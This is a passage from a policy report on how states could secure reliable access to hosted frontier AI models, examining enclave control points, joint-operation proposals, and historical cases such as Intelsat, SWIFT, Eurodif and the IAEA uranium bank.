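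Even then, a record of which node stopped would be useful evidence. The beneficiary would at least know whom to ask, though the record would not show whether the stop was deliberate.

### What joint computation costs

For the largest models, all of this is still theoretical, because multi-party computation is far too slow. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems for running language models and similar networks on encrypted or secret-shared data. It cites a published time of 164 seconds per token for a system that divides the work among three computers, running a model with 7 billion weights. It projects about 2.6 hours per token for a model with 405 billion. At that rate, a 100-token answer, a short paragraph, would take about eleven days.

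The projection is rough, and a model such as Kimi K3, which uses only a small part of its weights for each token, might do better than expected for its size. But Das and colleagues found that the largest model anyone had run under full cryptographic protection had 13 billion weights, a figure that had not risen since 2024.

Speeding up the service can create new ways to stop it. The 2.6-hour projection assumes a fast local network, because the three computers would exchange about 119 gigabytes for every token. Nodes in different countries would usually have slower connections. Putting them all in one building would solve that problem, but whoever controlled the building's electricity could then stop every node at once. The fastest approach Das and colleagues examined would take under seven minutes per token at the same size, not counting preparation. It relies on a separate party, called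 a dealer, to supply nearly five terabytes of fresh key material for each query, so the dealer could stop the service by withholding that material.

A beneficiary would want extra nodes as protection against refusals, but they also slow the computation. In *Federated Inference*, a 2026 study of jointly run models, a small test network took 72 milliseconds with two parties and 268 with five, even without network delay.

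Enclaves avoid nearly all of this overhead. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which running a program inside an enclave added less than 7 per cent overhead. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) argues that enclaves are currently the only practical way to protect large language models while they run. If a country is offered a frontier model without its weights in the next few years, the model will almost certainly run in an enclave.

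### Points of control around an enclave

Several parties have to act before an enclave can serve a model. The operator turns on the machine and loads the encrypted weights. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the software it started and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that this key belongs to a genuine chip. An attestation service, which the manufacturer, a cloud company or the provider may run, checks the signature and the certificate and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. If everything matches, the key holders send the enclave the key that decrypts the weights, and the enclave can answer questions.

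| Point of control | Who usually holds it | What happens after a refusal | How the beneficiary could reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | The operator and the host country's grid | The model stops at once | A second site, or generators of its own |
| Network | The operator, telecoms companies and the host country | Remote users lose the service at once | Several routes, or a site close to its users |
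| Key release | The provider, or a group of key holders | The model keeps running until it restarts or the key expires | A split key that lasts for years |
| Attestation service | The manufacturer, a cloud company or the provider | Nobody can confirm that a newly started machine is safe to send the key to | A checking service of its own |
| Vendor certificates | The manufacturer | Other parties stop accepting a revoked chip as genuine | Agreed rules on when a revocation counts |
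| Signed updates | The manufacturer, and whoever signs the model's software | Nothing at first, but key holders may later reject the outdated machine | A stock of updates and a fixed minimum version |

An enclave that already has the key can often run for months without further approval. But it normally keeps the key only in working memory, which a power cut erases. After even a one-minute interruption, the machine has to pass attestation again to get the key back. An operator that sides with the provider could therefore cut the power briefly, and the key holders could then stop the model by refusing to release the key again.

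Splitting the key among several states takes little computation, because the enclave does the heavy work and only the key needs slow cryptography. Cheng and colleagues observe that if the step that authorises use of a model is small enough, several parties can compute it jointly so that no single failure stops it. But this protects only one of the six points of control, and the service also depends on the other five.

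Suppose power, network, key release, attestation and certificates each work in 99 months out of 100, independently. This leaves out missed updates, which rarely stop a machine within a month. The chance of a year without interruption is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 per cent. Splitting the key among five holders, any three of whom can release it, raises this to 62 per cent if each holder is as reliable as the other components. Adding a second site with its own power and network raises it to 78 per cent. If the beneficiary also has its own attestation service that never fails, the chance rises to 88 per cent, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from the manufacturer's certificates.

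The percentages are only illustrations, but the last step shows a weakness in many plans for joint control. Five neutral states may hold the key while one company makes all the chips. If that company is American, the US government may be able to reach the certificates and updates through it without persuading any of the five states. Using chips from two manufacturers would help, but less so if both were in the same country.

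An update to the serving software could also allow the beneficiary fewer requests, or make the software shut down unless it receives a message from the provider every week. Attestation can protect the beneficiary as well as the provider, because the chip's signed fingerprint of the software shows whether it has changed. This works only if the beneficiary can inspect the approved version beforehand and object to a new one.

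### Where to put the enclaves

If the enclaves are in the provider's country, the provider or its government has access to the power supply, the network and probably the operator's staff. The host can switch the machines off even if neutral states hold the key, so the arrangement protects against a cutoff hardly better than an ordinary commercial interface does. Attestation still lets the beneficiary check that it is getting the promised model, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

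Machines in the beneficiary's country are much harder for the provider to stop, because the beneficiary controls the electricity and can connect its ministries directly. The provider can still refuse a new key or updates, and its government can order the operating company to withdraw its staff, so the beneficiary needs its own staff who can run the site. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on enclaves, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. Hosting the machines may therefore give the beneficiary possession of the weights. The provider could demand guards or inspectors at the site, but it might reasonably conclude that placing the machines there was close to handing over the weights.

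Hosting the model in a third country makes it harder for the beneficiary to take the weights and for the provider to cut the power, because neither has the machines in its own buildings. But the host can also stop the service, and the provider still can if it controls the key. A small host may depend on the provider for trade or defence, so it could stay neutral in an ordinary commercial dispute but give way to it in a serious one.

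Similar sites appear in proposals for checking whether states comply with AI agreements. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data centre that the parties verify together and can use to run computations without exposing private data. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" even for re-running part of another country's declared work. A data centre that served a whole country would need many more chips. An outage would also matter far more, because a hospital may not be able to wait a day for a result, as inspectors usually can.

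The parties could also put a complete set of enclaves in each of three countries, with enough capacity at each site for essential work. The beneficiary would lose its last site only if all three hosts refused, but a thief would need to break into only one. One site to release the weights plus three to block the service makes four, again n + 1. The key holders and the chip manufacturer could still stop all three sites together, unless the beneficiary had also obtained a key that does not expire and its own attestation service. A provider that agreed to all of this would have very little power left to cut the beneficiary off, and would rely mainly on the security of the chips to keep its weights secret.

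## Whether jointly operated infrastructure can be trusted enough

A beneficiary can calculate how many states it would take to stop a shared model, but it also has to judge whether those states would ever want to. Supporters of joint operation think a group of states would so rarely want to stop the model that a beneficiary can do without a readable copy of the weights. Nobody has run a frontier model jointly, so the evidence comes from detailed proposals and from older organisations whose members shared communications satellites, bank messages or enriched uranium.

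### Four meanings of "joint"

States can share a project by owning it together, voting on what it does, each holding a piece of its keys, or hosting its machines in several of their territories. Most proposals mix these, and a country that has one may wrongly assume it has the protection of another.

A shareholder has a right to part of the profits and perhaps part of the output, but it cannot make the operator answer its questions. A vote is more useful if the organisation decides by vote whom it serves and the threatened member can find enough allies. However, a vote does not protect the member against an order from a government with legal authority over the organisation.

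A beneficiary that holds a piece of the decryption key can, if enough other holders also refuse to use theirs, stop the model for everyone. This may be useful as a threat, but it cannot get the model running again after others have refused. In a cutoff, a beneficiary needs to be able to keep running the model. A site on its own territory comes closest to providing that ability, though the machines still need the decryption key and people to maintain them.

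### The case for trusting a joint project

Supporters of joint operation argue that no single member can stop the service. A group large enough to stop it would also cut off its own ministries and companies, so it would need a very strong reason. If only a few members close their sites, the others can keep the service running. The remaining risk is that many members turn against the beneficiary at once, which supporters consider tolerable.

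The claim that no single member can shut the model off has to hold in law as well as at every technical point of control. If one company runs all the machines, its home government can order it to shut them down, no matter how many states share the key.

Cutting a country off by switching off the machines would hurt every member, but closing its account would hurt mainly that country and free computing power for the rest. A partial remedy would be to give each member a year's supply of anonymous access tokens, digitally signed so that the service can verify them without revealing who received them. The other members could refuse to issue the next year's tokens, but until then they could not use the tokens to identify the excluded country. They might still block traffic from its network, so it would need to connect through another one.

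The other sites can carry on only if they have spare capacity. If three sites share the work equally and one closes, each of the others must do 50% more work. No site can therefore normally run at more than two-thirds of its capacity, and the members must buy 1.5 times the computing power they use. If half the machines are in one country, the members must buy twice what they use to survive losing them. When chips are scarce, they will be tempted to use the spare ones for everyday work.

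The tolerable risk of a cutoff depends on the alternative. In the earlier example, the beneficiary preferred hosted access over having a copy of the weights as long as that risk was below about 19 per cent.

### Who could stop the service in each proposal

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, sets out an unusually concrete plan for countries to jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The plan is tentative, and Forethought expects many of its specifics to be wrong. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries could join later, and members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project.

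The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. The project would reserve 10 per cent for countries in good standing, roughly those that refrain from unauthorised frontier training and from attacking members, and sell the remaining 23 per cent. Voting power would be proportional to equity, though companies that bought shares would get no vote. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

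Those rules would protect a member less than they seem to. The list of major decisions does not include reducing a member's share of the computing power, so the United States could apparently do that alone. The draft treaty at the end of the plan also leaves out the requirement for the founders' agreement. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and their shares carried no votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent of the votes, and could take major decisions alone too. A treaty could prevent this by fixing the American share of votes, as opposed to equity, at 52 per cent.

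The plan is stronger on control of the decryption key. Forethought suggests that, if technically feasible, the project should encrypt the weights and distribute parts of the key among the founders, with two-thirds of the parts needed for decryption. With nine parts, six would be needed, so any four holders could block decryption. The United States would hold only one part and could neither decrypt the weights nor block decryption alone. However, half the project's computing power would be on American soil, and the encryption is meant to stop the United States from seizing the data centres and taking the model for itself. It is not designed to address the beneficiary's main worry, which is that others will stop serving it.

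For the same purpose, the leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If any one of them could use a switch alone, a single state could cut users off. If each founder independently had a 1 per cent chance of using its switch in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be about 9 per cent in a year and 60 per cent over ten years. A switch that worked only on machines in the founder's own territory, or that needed several founders to act together, would be much less dangerous to users.

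Countries that joined later would have no part of the key and, as far as the plan specifies, no data centres. Countries in good standing outside the project could buy restricted API access to the models the project chose to offer. For them, the arrangement would be ordinary hosted access with a share of the profits.

Belfield discusses a project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together with private companies. The computing clusters would be in the United States, protected by its national security agencies. Allies would contribute money and resources, but he thinks Washington would probably make the decisions after notifying or consulting them, because voting could produce gridlock or let the allies outvote the United States. Their influence would come from what they negotiated before joining and from their ability to leave, though leaving would be very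 expensive for an ally that had given up its own programme.

Belfield describes two ways for the allies to use the finished model. They could get direct access from the central project, in which case the US government could stop the service on its own. Or the project could securely transfer the weights to a licensed body in each country, either a company or a public agency, which would adapt the model and serve it locally. Inspectors would check that nobody copied the weights or trained the model to do dangerous things.

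The licensed body would make a cutoff much harder, though a lot depends on what kind of organization it is. If it were a public agency with a readable copy and its own machines, the country would effectively possess the weights, and the United States could withhold only later versions, chips and support. If it were the local subsidiary of an American cloud company, an American order might stop it as quickly as the central service.

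Belfield compares his project to the Joint Strike Fighter, the programme that developed the F-35 aircraft, in which allies shared the costs and received different levels of access. Turkey was a partner that made parts for the aircraft and had already paid more than a billion dollars by 2019. That year the United States expelled it for buying a Russian air-defence system, and none of its F-35s ever reached Turkey.

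The partnership of middle-sized economies that Abecassis and colleagues propose would exclude both the United States and China. Each member would in effect exchange a national programme for part of a common one. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, renew the case for it after the events of June 2026. They note that Anthropic had opened Project Glasswing to European bodies, including the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO, ten days before the American order shut them out. Apart from protection against cutoffs, they also want a partnership because its members would help decide how to train and test the models.

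Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write that a partnership would guarantee its members access to its own models, but that is true only if the members design it that way. Abecassis and colleagues leave the founders to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally, release them openly or combine these approaches, although they assume licensing for illustration. A licence with a copy of the weights could amount to possession, whereas a central service would have an operator who could stop it. Abecassis and colleagues also focus on the machines for training and leave the machines for serving the model to the members.

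Abecassis and colleagues argue that members with different strategic interests would find it hard to sustain "blanket withholding" of a technology. This seems right when the members are trying to keep a model from everyone outside the group, since some member would usually want to sell it. Excluding one member is easier, because the others need to agree only about that country.

| Proposal | Who could cut a country off alone | Who could do it together |
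|---|---|---|
| Forethought's project | The United States, through decisions that need only a simple majority; possibly any founder with a kill switch | Four of the nine founders, by refusing to decrypt the weights |
| Belfield's project with direct access | The US government | Nobody else is needed |
| Belfield's project with licensed bodies | The licensed body or its home government; the US government for later versions | The project and the inspectors, if the licence needs renewal |
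| Partnership of middle-sized economies | The operator or its host, if one site serves everyone | As many members as the voting rules require |

### Intelsat and the Symphonie satellites

Forethought based its design on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in 1964. The United States could have built a system alone but wanted a diplomatic success against the Soviet Union, especially among developing countries. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, managed the satellites and cast the American votes.

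Voting shares followed expected use, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent at first. New members could reduce this share, but not below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, so at least some Europeans had to agree. But for some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra 12.5 per cent fell to 8.5 if the members had not agreed after sixty days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 per cent. If those three sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay such a decision for two months but could not stop it.

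In practice the members took most decisions unanimously, and the satellites covered the whole world by 1969. The agreements that came into force in 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent and began to move management from Comsat to Intelsat itself. So a dominant founder can accept a smaller role later. But everyone in 1964 expected the American technological lead to shrink. Forethought concedes that if American dominance in AI grew, Washington might be less willing to make the same trade.

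European members of Intelsat had a harder time when they wanted their own satellites. In June 1967 France and West Germany, both founding members, agreed to build two communications satellites called Symphonie. The CIA memorandum *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970) attributed this to a desire to catch up in aerospace technology, win more Intelsat contracts and avoid a minor role in satellite communications. The Europeans had a grievance about contracts. Even in 1972, when Americans supplied 52 per cent of Intelsat's capital, it spent 92 per cent of its money in the United States.

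American officials wanted a single global system. According to the CIA, they feared that regional systems would take traffic from Intelsat, which had to cover its own costs while governments could subsidise its rivals. They also worried about radio interference, though experience showed that operators could probably avoid it. A presidential directive of September 1965 had already barred American agencies from giving help that would significantly encourage other countries' communications satellite systems.

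Symphonie's directors approached NASA for a rocket in 1968. The agency replied that it would launch the satellites for a fee if both sides agreed that the satellites were experimental. The French and Germans took this as a refusal to launch satellites for regular service, and kept to their plan to use a European rocket, Europa II. In spring 1970 they also failed to obtain several important satellite components from American manufacturers. By then the estimated cost had risen from $40 million to almost $130 million.

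The United States, which owned the rockets, also tied its launch policy to voting in Intelsat. In October 1970 the State Department told the Europeans that it would launch a regional satellite unless Intelsat found against the satellite. The Europeans understood that such a finding would require a two-thirds vote. In February 1971, though the Europeans had not lost any vote in Intelsat, the State Department changed the rule to require two-thirds of the members to vote in favour. If all 77 members voted, the Europeans would have needed 26 supporters under the October rule, as they understood it, but 52 under the February one.

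Europa II failed in November 1971, and the Europeans cancelled it in April 1973. The Soviet Union could not launch Symphonie before 1976, so France and West Germany went back to NASA. In the June 1974 agreement, they confirmed that the satellites were experimental and promised to comply with Intelsat's decisions if that changed. NASA launched the satellites in December 1974 and August 1975. By then European governments had approved the Ariane rocket, partly because they could not get firm assurances about American launches.

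France and West Germany kept their access to Intelsat's satellites throughout the dispute, so the case favours joint operation as far as existing service goes. It is less encouraging about a member's ability to build a substitute. American officials could restrict Symphonie because the satellites needed American rockets, and Intelsat's voting rules gave the Europeans no say over those rockets. A joint AI project that bought its chips from one country would have the same weakness.

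### SWIFT and the law of its host

Banks use SWIFT to send one another payment instructions. A group of banks founded it in 1973 as a cooperative under Belgian law, and it now connects more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries and territories. Its members own it and elect its board, so its ownership is more fully shared than it would be under any of the AI proposals.

In March 2012 the Council of the European Union banned the supply of financial messaging services to Iranian banks that were under EU sanctions. SWIFT disconnected them two days later. Its chief executive, Lázaro Campos, called the step extraordinary and unprecedented. As a Belgian company, SWIFT had to obey European law, so its members had no say in the decision. Farrell and Newman describe how the United States put pressure on SWIFT and on European governments before the ban. The banks regained access in early 2016,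 after Iran had reached a nuclear agreement with the leading powers.

SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks for a second time in November 2018, when the United States restored its sanctions on Iran. European law did not require this suspension. The EU opposed the sanctions and had told European companies not to comply with them. SWIFT called its decision regrettable and said it had acted to protect the stability of the financial system. American officials had warned that SWIFT could face sanctions itself, and many of its member banks needed access to the dollar. A state can therefore stop a service hosted outside its territory if the operator or the service's other members need something from that state.

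After Russia invaded Ukraine, an EU regulation of 1 March 2022 required SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks from 12 March. Russian users had won a seat on SWIFT's board in 2015, but the seat gave them no way to resist the regulation. Russia's own messaging system, which it started building in 2014 when politicians first talked of disconnecting the country from SWIFT, helped them more. By 2022 Russian banks could use this system at home, although few foreign banks had joined.

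The list of Russian banks gives some support to the argument for joint operation. The EU at first left out Sberbank and Gazprombank, through which European customers paid for much of their Russian oil and gas. European governments were evidently reluctant to cut a connection they needed. They added Sberbank in June, when they were also preparing to stop buying most Russian oil. Europe's need for the connection protected only some banks, and it protected Sberbank only until Europe could more easily do without it.

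Having machines in several countries did not protect the disconnected banks. SWIFT has data centres in the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United States, which keep the service running if one fails. But one organisation runs them all, so an order to that organisation takes effect at every site. The American site also gave the US government legal access to data stored there. After the attacks of September 2001, the Treasury subpoenaed records of international payments, a programme that newspapers revealed in 2006. SWIFT later changed its systems to keep messages sent within Europe out of the American data centre.

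### Iran's share in Eurodif

Eurodif enriched uranium at Tricastin in southern France for use in nuclear power stations. France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden set up the company in 1973, and Sweden soon withdrew. In 1975 Iran bought 40 per cent of Sofidif, a French-Iranian company that held 25 per cent of Eurodif. This gave Iran an indirect 10 per cent stake in Eurodif and a claim to a corresponding share of the fuel. Iran also lent France's Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion towards the plant.

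The plant began production in 1979, the year of Iran's revolution. The new government abandoned most of the Shah's nuclear programme and stopped its payments to Eurodif. Eurodif demanded compensation, and Iran demanded its loan back. Eurodif then tried, in the French courts, to freeze the money that the Atomic Energy Commission owed Iran. In March 1984 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, held that immunity need not protect money that a foreign state had committed to the commercial activity on which the claim was based.

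France repaid the loan in stages and reached a final settlement with Iran in 1991. Iran kept its indirect stake in the plant, which operated until 2012 but never delivered enriched uranium to Iran. Iranian officials have since cited the case as a reason for enriching uranium at home.

Eurodif is better evidence of the limits of ownership than of a broken promise, because Iran had broken off its own side of the contract and for several years did not want the fuel. Iran's money was in France, which gave France leverage. Iran held nothing comparable from France and had no share in running the plant that would have let it take delivery. Meanwhile, the other partners received their fuel. A beneficiary that pays for part of a data centre abroad could end up in Iran's position unless it pays in instalments as it receives service, or holds something of equal value in return.

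### What would have protected the excluded members

A treaty can reduce the host state's legal power by giving a jointly run organisation immunity from that state's courts and officials, as many international organisations have. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, had no such immunity from EU sanctions law. But immunity does not stop an organisation's members from excluding one of their own. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks from Basel, has extensive legal immunities, and it still suspended the Russian central bank in March 2022. A joint AI project would need both immunity and a rule that made exclusion difficult.

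That rule has to take account of members who vote together. In Forethought's plan, the nine founders would hold 67 per cent of the equity, just over the two-thirds needed for a major decision, so together they could exclude any other member. An 80 per cent threshold would require support from other members, but it would also make it harder to act against a member using the model for an attack. Smaller members can also form blocs. The Europeans negotiated the Intelsat agreements together to get better terms, and Forethought recommends that other democracies form a coalition before approaching the United States about AGI.

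If a partnership of middle-sized economies includes several EU members, their data centres are in one legal territory for sanctions. Germany, France, the Netherlands and Sweden have separate governments and could each hold a piece of a key, but an EU regulation binds companies in all four at the same moment. EU members have some protection because the Union normally needs unanimity to impose sanctions. South Korea, Canada and Britain would have no such veto, so they should want at least one complete site outside the EU, with a separate operator who could start it without a key from inside the EU.

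A substitute helps only if the excluded country can develop it in time. Europe had the engineers for Ariane, and no treaty stopped it from building a rocket. Russia had eight years to prepare between the first threats and its disconnection. A beneficiary that has accepted a limit on training may have neither the time nor the right to build an equivalent model.

Chips would be the equivalent of the American rockets. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that their partnership would depend on chips sold mainly by American companies, and say it should minimise its use of foreign-owned computing power. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write that Europe has roughly a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States and that a large gap will probably remain through 2030. New techniques let data centres in different countries train one model together, but they do not increase the supply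 of chips. If the partnership were denied chips, the harm would at least be gradual, because its existing machines would keep working.

An example shows how much can remain after the members have fixed their voting rules. Suppose that over the life of an agreement there is a 5 per cent chance that the members vote to exclude a country, a 10 per cent chance that the host's law forces them to, and a 10 per cent chance that the state supplying the chips does. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is

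1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.23.

A perfect voting rule would remove the 5 per cent and leave 19 per cent, still slightly above the level at which the beneficiary in the earlier example preferred a copy. Removing the legal risk instead would reduce the total to 14.5 per cent. The percentages are invented, but a country that worries more about its host or chip supplier than about its fellow members should use its bargaining power to reduce those risks before it asks for more votes.

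### How far decades of reliable service carry over

Supporters can reply that the excluded countries are exceptions. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade and served most of the world for much longer. Eurodif supplied its European partners for more than thirty years. In nearly half a century, SWIFT has disconnected banks from Iran, North Korea, Russia and Belarus, about 2 per cent of the countries it serves. If a beneficiary's risk of being cut off were really 2 per cent, the benefits of joint operation would far outweigh it.

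But most of the other 98 per cent never had a quarrel with Europe or the United States serious enough to test the service. A country that wants its share to survive such a quarrel needs to know what proportion of the members that had one were cut off. That proportion must be much higher, but calculating it requires deciding which quarrels count. All of SWIFT's country-wide exclusions also date from 2012 or later, so its early decades may be a poor guide to the present.

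Members of a communications network have a protection against exclusion that members of a joint AI project lack. A telephone call or a bank payment needs someone at each end, so when a network excludes one country, the remaining members lose their connection to it. European energy buyers had this problem with Russian banks. But if a joint AI project excludes South Korea, a hospital in Canada gets the same answers as before. Enriched uranium is a closer comparison to AI, since Eurodif could sell to one customer what it withheld from another.

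The remaining members would still lose South Korea's money and engineers, and they might worry about being cut off next. Those losses could be large in a partnership where no member could afford the project alone, but small in one where the United States supplied half the machines and most of the expertise. A beneficiary therefore has more reason to trust a partnership of similar-sized states, if that partnership can get the chips.

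Governments may also have stronger reasons to exclude a country from an AI project than from a telephone system. A frontier model can help find weaknesses in another country's computer systems, so members might regard continued service to a hostile government as arming it. They would probably cut off access fastest in a security crisis, when the excluded country most needed the model for its own defence.

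The historical record should therefore reassure some countries more than others, depending on which states they expect to quarrel with. Canada might reasonably trust a project with Japan, South Korea, Britain and several European states to keep serving it through a dispute with the United States, if the project already had its chips and did not use an American operator. India, which has bought Russian oil and weapons despite Western objections, could find itself in a dispute with most of those same states, and would have much better reason to insist on a copy of the weights.

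## Withdrawal for breach and release of the weights after a wrongful cutoff

A provider that hands over the weights gives up its main means of enforcing the agreement. The beneficiary has promised to limit its own AI work, and if it secretly starts a large training run, a provider that hosts the model can end the service. In the earlier model of credibility, a cutoff lowers the beneficiary's payoff from 100 to −60, a loss of 160. If inspectors would catch a secret programme half the time, the expected loss is 80, enough to deter the beneficiary from a programme that would gain it 40. If the beneficiary already holds the weights, however, the provider can withhold only new versions and technical support. If those are worth 30, the expected loss falls to 15, which is too small to deter cheating unless the beneficiary also fears sanctions or the loss of its chips.

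### What the provider loses with the weights

A host can also respond to problems much less serious than a broken treaty. Toh and Jain (2026) write in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a host can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. If criminals stole a ministry's password and began writing malware with the model, the host could notice and close that account without cutting off the rest of the government. A provider that had delivered the weights would probably never learn of the theft.

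The provider would also lose the ability to repair the model. Anthropic could put its new filter for Fable 5 in front of every user, but a provider that has released the weights can only send the beneficiary a similar fix, which the beneficiary need not install. Removing the existing safeguards is also cheap. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that undid the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion weights for less than $200 of computing. Users can even weaken safeguards by accident, because *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that harmless-looking retraining sometimes has this effect and that standard tests often miss it. A beneficiary that adapted its copy to a local language might therefore weaken the safeguards without knowing it.

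A licence is a poor substitute for these controls. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations of Chinese military use of Meta's models, even though the licence explicitly prohibited such use.

These warnings mostly concern weights that anyone can download. A copy delivered to one government is less dangerous if that government guards it well and leaves the safeguards in place. Some of what the provider loses is also what the beneficiary hopes to gain. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists as a benefit of open weights that they spread the capacity to develop and govern AI beyond a few powerful countries and laboratories. Monitoring also has a drawback for the beneficiary, because a host that looks for misuse can read a foreign government's questions.

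### Guarantees that lapse

An unconditional guarantee of access holds whatever the country does. Possessing the weights comes close to such a guarantee, because the country's copy keeps working even if the country breaks every other promise. A conditional guarantee lapses if the country commits a proven breach. This lets the provider threaten loss of the guarantee as a penalty, while still protecting a country that complies.

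The word "proven" matters because a guarantee that lapses on suspicion protects a country only while the provider trusts it. But proof may be hard to get. Scher and Thiergart found in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they examined for verifying AI agreements needed years more research. They were more hopeful about physical inspections of data centres, interviews and whistleblower programmes. A provider might therefore be fairly sure for months that a beneficiary was cheating before it could prove this to anyone else.

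One compromise is to let the provider restrict the service during an inquiry, with a deadline, while hospitals and other essential users keep their access. The agreement should also match the penalty to the breach. A beneficiary should not lose its model for filing an inspection report late, and if one official misuses an account, that official should lose the account.

### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

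Governments have set up a conditional guarantee of this kind for nuclear fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium, the material used to make reactor fuel. The aim is to let countries rely on buying fuel instead of building enrichment plants, which could also produce material for weapons. The IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors approved the reserve in December 2010 as a supply of last resort.

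The bank holds 90 tonnes at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan, and deliveries filled it in late 2019. According to the IAEA, the stock would typically provide one full load or three reloads for a 1,000-megawatt reactor. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) puts the funding at $150 million, including $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett and nearly as much from the United States.

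A country qualifies for uranium from the bank if exceptional circumstances have disrupted the fuel supply to one of its power plants and it cannot get fuel from the market, another state or anywhere else. According to the IAEA, it must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which the agency inspects its nuclear activities. The agency must have concluded in its latest safeguards report that the country diverted no declared nuclear material, and the Board must not be considering any safeguards issue involving the country. The IAEA's Director General decides whether a request meets these criteria and keeps the Board informed. The country pays the full cost of restocking the bank and may use the uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor.

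Under the last of these criteria, an unresolved safeguards issue before the Board is enough to disqualify a country, even if no breach has been proven. Governments that had cut off a country's fuel could therefore try to raise such an issue and keep it open. Harvey argues in *From Theory to Reality* that the Board could reject a spurious accusation by majority vote. When he wrote, around 2011, 14 of the Board's 35 members belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, where many governments were wary of any restriction on national nuclear programmes.

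Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, had the opposite worry. Goldschmidt (2009) wanted the draft criteria to exclude a country if the agency's staff had found any indication that they judged to raise a possible proliferation concern. This would keep uranium from some cheats who hadn't yet been caught, but it would also let officials deny fuel to an innocent country on suspicion alone. The drafters of an AI agreement face the same choice. A beneficiary that has given up its own AI programme has more to lose from a loose standard than a country using the uranium bank, which doesn't have to renounce enrichment.

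World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* reports that John Ritch, a former American ambassador to the IAEA who then led the nuclear industry's trade association, doubted that the bank would ever matter. He said nobody had explained how a law-abiding country would get fuel through the IAEA from the same governments that had refused to supply it. The bank partly meets this objection because its uranium already exists and belongs to the agency. A separate Russian reserve at Angarsk in Siberia, which held 120 tonnes when Harvey described it, is weaker in this respect because Russia owns the uranium and has to hand it over, although the Director General decides when to release it. The IAEA's bank is in landlocked Kazakhstan and has transit agreements with Russia and China, but it would be of limited use if its neighbours stopped the trains.

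Nobody has tested any of this yet. The Ulba plant has said that no country has requested uranium from the bank since it opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, so the Director General has never had to release fuel against the wishes of a powerful supplier. Kazakhstanskaya Pravda (2026) still gave the contents as 90 tonnes in 60 cylinders in January 2026, after inspectors had checked all of the cylinders for leaks. The lack of requests may mean that the fuel market works well, that suppliers see little point in cutting off a country that has a substitute, or that one reactor load is too little to change anyone's plans.

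### A supplier's promise not to interrupt

A companion scheme, the Nuclear Fuel Assurance, tries to bind the supplier's government directly. The signatories to the model agreement in the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011) are the supplier state, the recipient state and the IAEA. The supplier state promises not to block or interrupt deliveries under a commercial contract. Once the IAEA's Director General has confirmed that the recipient meets the conditions, the supplier state must promptly issue an export licence, whose text is annexed to the agreement.

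The supplier may then revoke the licence only if its international obligations or its own published export standards require this. The exception for published standards could be large, because the model agreement doesn't stop the supplier from changing them. The licence is also suspended whenever the Director General cannot confirm that the recipient still qualifies. The agreement lasts at most three years, and the parties settle disputes by negotiation unless they agree on another method.

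Harvey acknowledges that no court could punish a supplier for reneging. He thinks the certificate would still help, because a supplier that refused a country the IAEA had just cleared could be accused of acting for political reasons. The certificate therefore makes a cutoff more damaging to the supplier's reputation, but it doesn't provide fuel if the supplier refuses anyway.

Under this scheme the supplier can also demand its uranium back after a breach. Inspectors can check whether the recipient has complied by weighing the uranium and counting the cylinders. A beneficiary ordered to return a model could hand over one disk and keep a copy on another, and inspectors would have great difficulty detecting it.

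### Releasing the key after a wrongful cutoff

Under a hybrid arrangement, the provider would keep control of the model for as long as it kept its promise. The provider hosts the model, but the beneficiary also has an encrypted copy of the weights, with the key split among several holders. If the provider or its government wrongly cuts off the service, the holders release their shares of the key, and the beneficiary can decrypt the weights and run the model itself. If the beneficiary breaks the agreement, the provider may stop the service and the holders do not release their shares.

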